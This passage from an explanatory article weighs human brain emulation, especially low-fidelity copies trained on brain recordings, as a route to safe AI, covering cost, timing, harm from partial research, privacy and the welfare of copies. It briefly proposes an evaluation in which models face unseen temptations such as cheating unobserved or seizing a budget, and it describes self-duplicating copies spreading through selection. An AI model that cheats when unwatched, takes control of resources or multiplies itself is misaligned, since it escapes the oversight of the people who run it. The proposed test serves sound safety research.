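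A commenter on the 2023 dialogue also doubted that brain donors would be safe to copy, expecting anyone who volunteered for a scan that destroys the brain to be highly unusual and possibly a "dangerous fanatic". This concern doesn't apply to the low-fidelity route, which leaves its volunteers alive. Researchers can choose from many ordinary people, and a copy can query the original when uncertain, as the deferring imitators do.

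### Situations new to both

Some situations would be as strange to Anna as to her copy. Nobody has woken up as one of a thousand copies, lived without a body or thought a hundred times faster than everyone else. At that speed, waiting an hour for a person to reply would feel like more than four days.

Researchers can't measure d in these situations, because they can't observe what Anna would do, and they can only guess at h. The copy might fail because its training contained nothing similar. For example, it learned from a brain that constantly received signals from a heart, lungs and stomach, and a simulator might supply these badly or not at all. But even a perfect copy of a person might break down without a body. If the copy behaved strangely, its builders might be unable to tell whether it was inaccurate or was reacting as Anna would, so they might not know whether better recordings would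 help.

Power is a more familiar case, since some people have it. Researchers could study officials and company directors to learn how people in general respond to it. But no official has had the power of someone who can make copies of themselves and have them all work on the same plan.

A population of copies that starts with good values may not keep them. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford, whose workshop talk Rao summarises, argued that a successful emulation would have human values from the start, so nobody would have to write them down, but then asked what natural selection would do to a population of emulations. Suppose that one copy in a hundred likes to duplicate itself and its line doubles every month, while the other 99 never duplicate. After seven months, that line has 128 members and is the majority. Such a shift can happen even if no copy learns anything, because the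 owners may choose which ones to duplicate. Avramidou proposes shaping the environment so that cooperation with humans spreads.

### The case against relying on emulation

The fullest sceptical assessment is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by the LessWrong user djbinder. It argues that emulations would arrive too late, cost too much and do little for safety. djbinder developed it with help from the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations. The figures are rough estimates.

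The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but doesn't expect human emulation before the mid-2040s at current levels of investment. Even with AGI's help, emulation would probably take at least another year, because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature and researchers would want to scan and test at least one mouse before destroying a human brain.

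A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Storing the state of each would fill the memory of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour and ran at one to five times human speed, it would be 40 to 200 times as expensive for the same work.

djbinder doubts that an emulation would be easier to trust than an AI system. Researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and they will have put far more work into testing it. Small changes in brain chemistry can alter someone's personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble a person who has been on a drug for months. Language models already contain a rich picture of human values, and living people can answer questions without a brain scan.

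The author was assessing wiring-based emulation, so some of these points don't apply to the low-fidelity kind.

| Point in the memo | Does it apply to a low-fidelity emulation? |
|---|---|
| Preparing and scanning a brain takes months or years | No, but recording takes hundreds of hours of a living person's time |
| Each emulation needs tens of thousands of chips | Probably not. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights would fit on three H100s |
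| Wrong learning rules would distort the personality | Yes. The model must either learn these rules from recordings or do without them |
| Researchers can inspect AI systems more easily | Hardly, because a low-fidelity emulation is also an artificial network |
| Language models already contain much about human values | Yes |
| Purpose-built AI would do most work better | Yes |

Nobody knows how large a low-fidelity model of a person would have to be, so the three chips are only an illustration. But the table suggests that this route avoids the memo's objections about cost by becoming more like ordinary AI. Its supporters then have to explain what a low-fidelity emulation offers that a language model doesn't. They might answer that the emulation's values would stay more stable in new situations. Researchers could test this by training two equally capable models, one with brain recordings and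 one without, and exposing both to temptations that were missing from training, such as a chance to cheat unobserved or to take control of a budget. If the model trained with recordings did no better, the safety argument would be much weaker.

The memo also considers distilling a finished emulation into a smaller network. The author guesses that the next few seconds of someone's behaviour would be fairly easy to capture, but is much less confident about how their beliefs change over months or years. Engineers can rerun an emulation as often as they like to get more data, but they can't rerun a person like Anna, so the low-fidelity route faces the same problem with less data.

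One of the most popular proposed uses of emulations is to run copies of trusted AI-safety researchers at high speed. To do research, the copies would have to keep learning new things for weeks at a time, but in the comments on the 2023 dialogue, davidad said that uploads made by any known process would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even with that problem solved, davidad didn't think uploading would be enough to save the world, and was no longer pursuing it partly for that reason. One commenter thought that ordinary human researchers given a hundred years could probably solve alignment, if it can be solved at all. Another guessed that they would choose a plausible but wrong solution.

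### Would it arrive in time?

The 2024 workshop gave two estimates for how long a human low-fidelity emulation would take, 7 years and 20 years, which meant 2031 and 2044. Both assumed large amounts of funding that no one has yet provided. By the same estimates, a fully funded project that began in January 2027 would finish in 2034 or 2047. The Stanford project may have its 14,000 hours of scans by late 2031, but it isn't trying to copy anyone's personality.

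AI has meanwhile advanced quickly. By December 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research. Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly everything still range from a few years to several decades. If the 7-year estimate is right, a low-fidelity emulation would arrive before such AI under the slower forecasts, but if the 20-year estimate is right, it would do so only under the slowest.

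More capable AI could speed up the modelling, but Anna's brain would still have to be recorded in real time. At five hours a day, 140 hours of scanning takes four weeks. With a hundred scanners, a hundred people could finish in the same four weeks, so a model of the typical mind might follow AGI within months. A copy that captured how one person learns and changes over the years would take years of recording.

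A late emulation could still be valuable if governments had halted AI development in the meantime. djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that political conditions would allow a worldwide moratorium, which makes a 1% chance of both. These numbers are little more than guesses.

### Could partial success do harm?

Some people oppose emulation research even though they would welcome a finished human emulation. They argue that the research would first produce many partial results, such as accurate models of single neurons or of how the cortex learns. AI companies could use these results to build more powerful systems long before anyone finished an emulation. 80,000 Hours also warns that technology developed for emulation could help people build less safe kinds of AI.

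Suppose a project has a 5% chance of complete success and a 60% chance of stalling after it has produced something that AI companies can use. For the project to do more good than harm in expectation, complete success would have to do more than 12 times as much good as the partial results would do harm.

The opponents' argument is especially strong against low-fidelity emulation. When engineers use machine learning to fill a gap in their knowledge of the brain, they are likely to find a method that works before they find the one that people use. Each gap filled this way would make the system more capable but not necessarily more human. It could behave like a person for 30 seconds, then less and less like one as it learned by inhuman rules.

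djbinder replies that neuroscience contributes very little to current AI progress, perhaps 3%. An investment of $100 million in emulation would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.0021 years, so the investment would bring AI forward by less than a day. The memo also allows for a breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of progress. That would raise neuroscience's share to 10% and the effect of the $100 million to about two and a half days.

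The opponents accept that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. They think this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far, so the past is a poor guide to a project that comes close to success. The memo's calculation also treats the $100 million as average neuroscience spending, whereas an emulation project would aim directly at whatever makes brains intelligent. The memo's reply is convincing for small projects that make ordinary progress, but much less convincing for a project that nearly works.

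Another argument that a low-fidelity model would do little harm holds only if the model cannot work out things nobody has taught it. Such a model would add little danger, because language models can already apply much of what people know, but it would also be of little use to anyone hoping to run safety researchers at high speed. The worry is about models that do have this ability, which would interest companies such as Netholabs too.

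### The people recorded and the copies

The low-fidelity group at the 2024 workshop listed privacy and the misuse of data among its main concerns. According to Rao, it also called for open data, which makes privacy harder to protect and misuse harder to prevent. A good copy of a person would be more sensitive than their brain scans, because others could question it without the person's knowledge. A fraudster could try a thousand stories on the copy and send the real person only the one that worked.

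Today's copies of individuals are far too crude for much of this. But recordings last, and someone might build a much better copy from the same files in ten years. Anna could ask the researchers to delete her files, but that wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from them. Volunteers' consent would therefore need to cover later uses of their data, including whether anyone may build a model of them in particular.

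The copy might also need protection. The workshop's list of risks for the low-fidelity route includes "s-risks", outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale. Testing for suffering would be hard because training rewards the copy for reacting as Anna does. If she cries out when she burns her hand, the copy will learn to cry out whether or not it feels anything.

Looking inside the model might not settle the question either. At the workshop, Janis Hesse of the University of California, Berkeley, presented research suggesting that conscious perception depends on feedback within the brain, while signals that only travel forwards produce unconscious perception. If that is right, it would matter whether the model has the same kind of feedback. Qian and colleagues found that fitting a model to recordings can get such mechanisms wrong.

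Building a copy would cost far more than running it, so its owner would have a strong incentive to sell as many as possible. If the copies could suffer, wrongly assuming that they couldn't would affect all of them. The memo leaves moral status aside, except to note that distilling an emulation might mean running a person through years of experience to produce training data. Low-fidelity training can start from recordings of a volunteer who is free to stop, but later practice in a simulator would raise the same concern.
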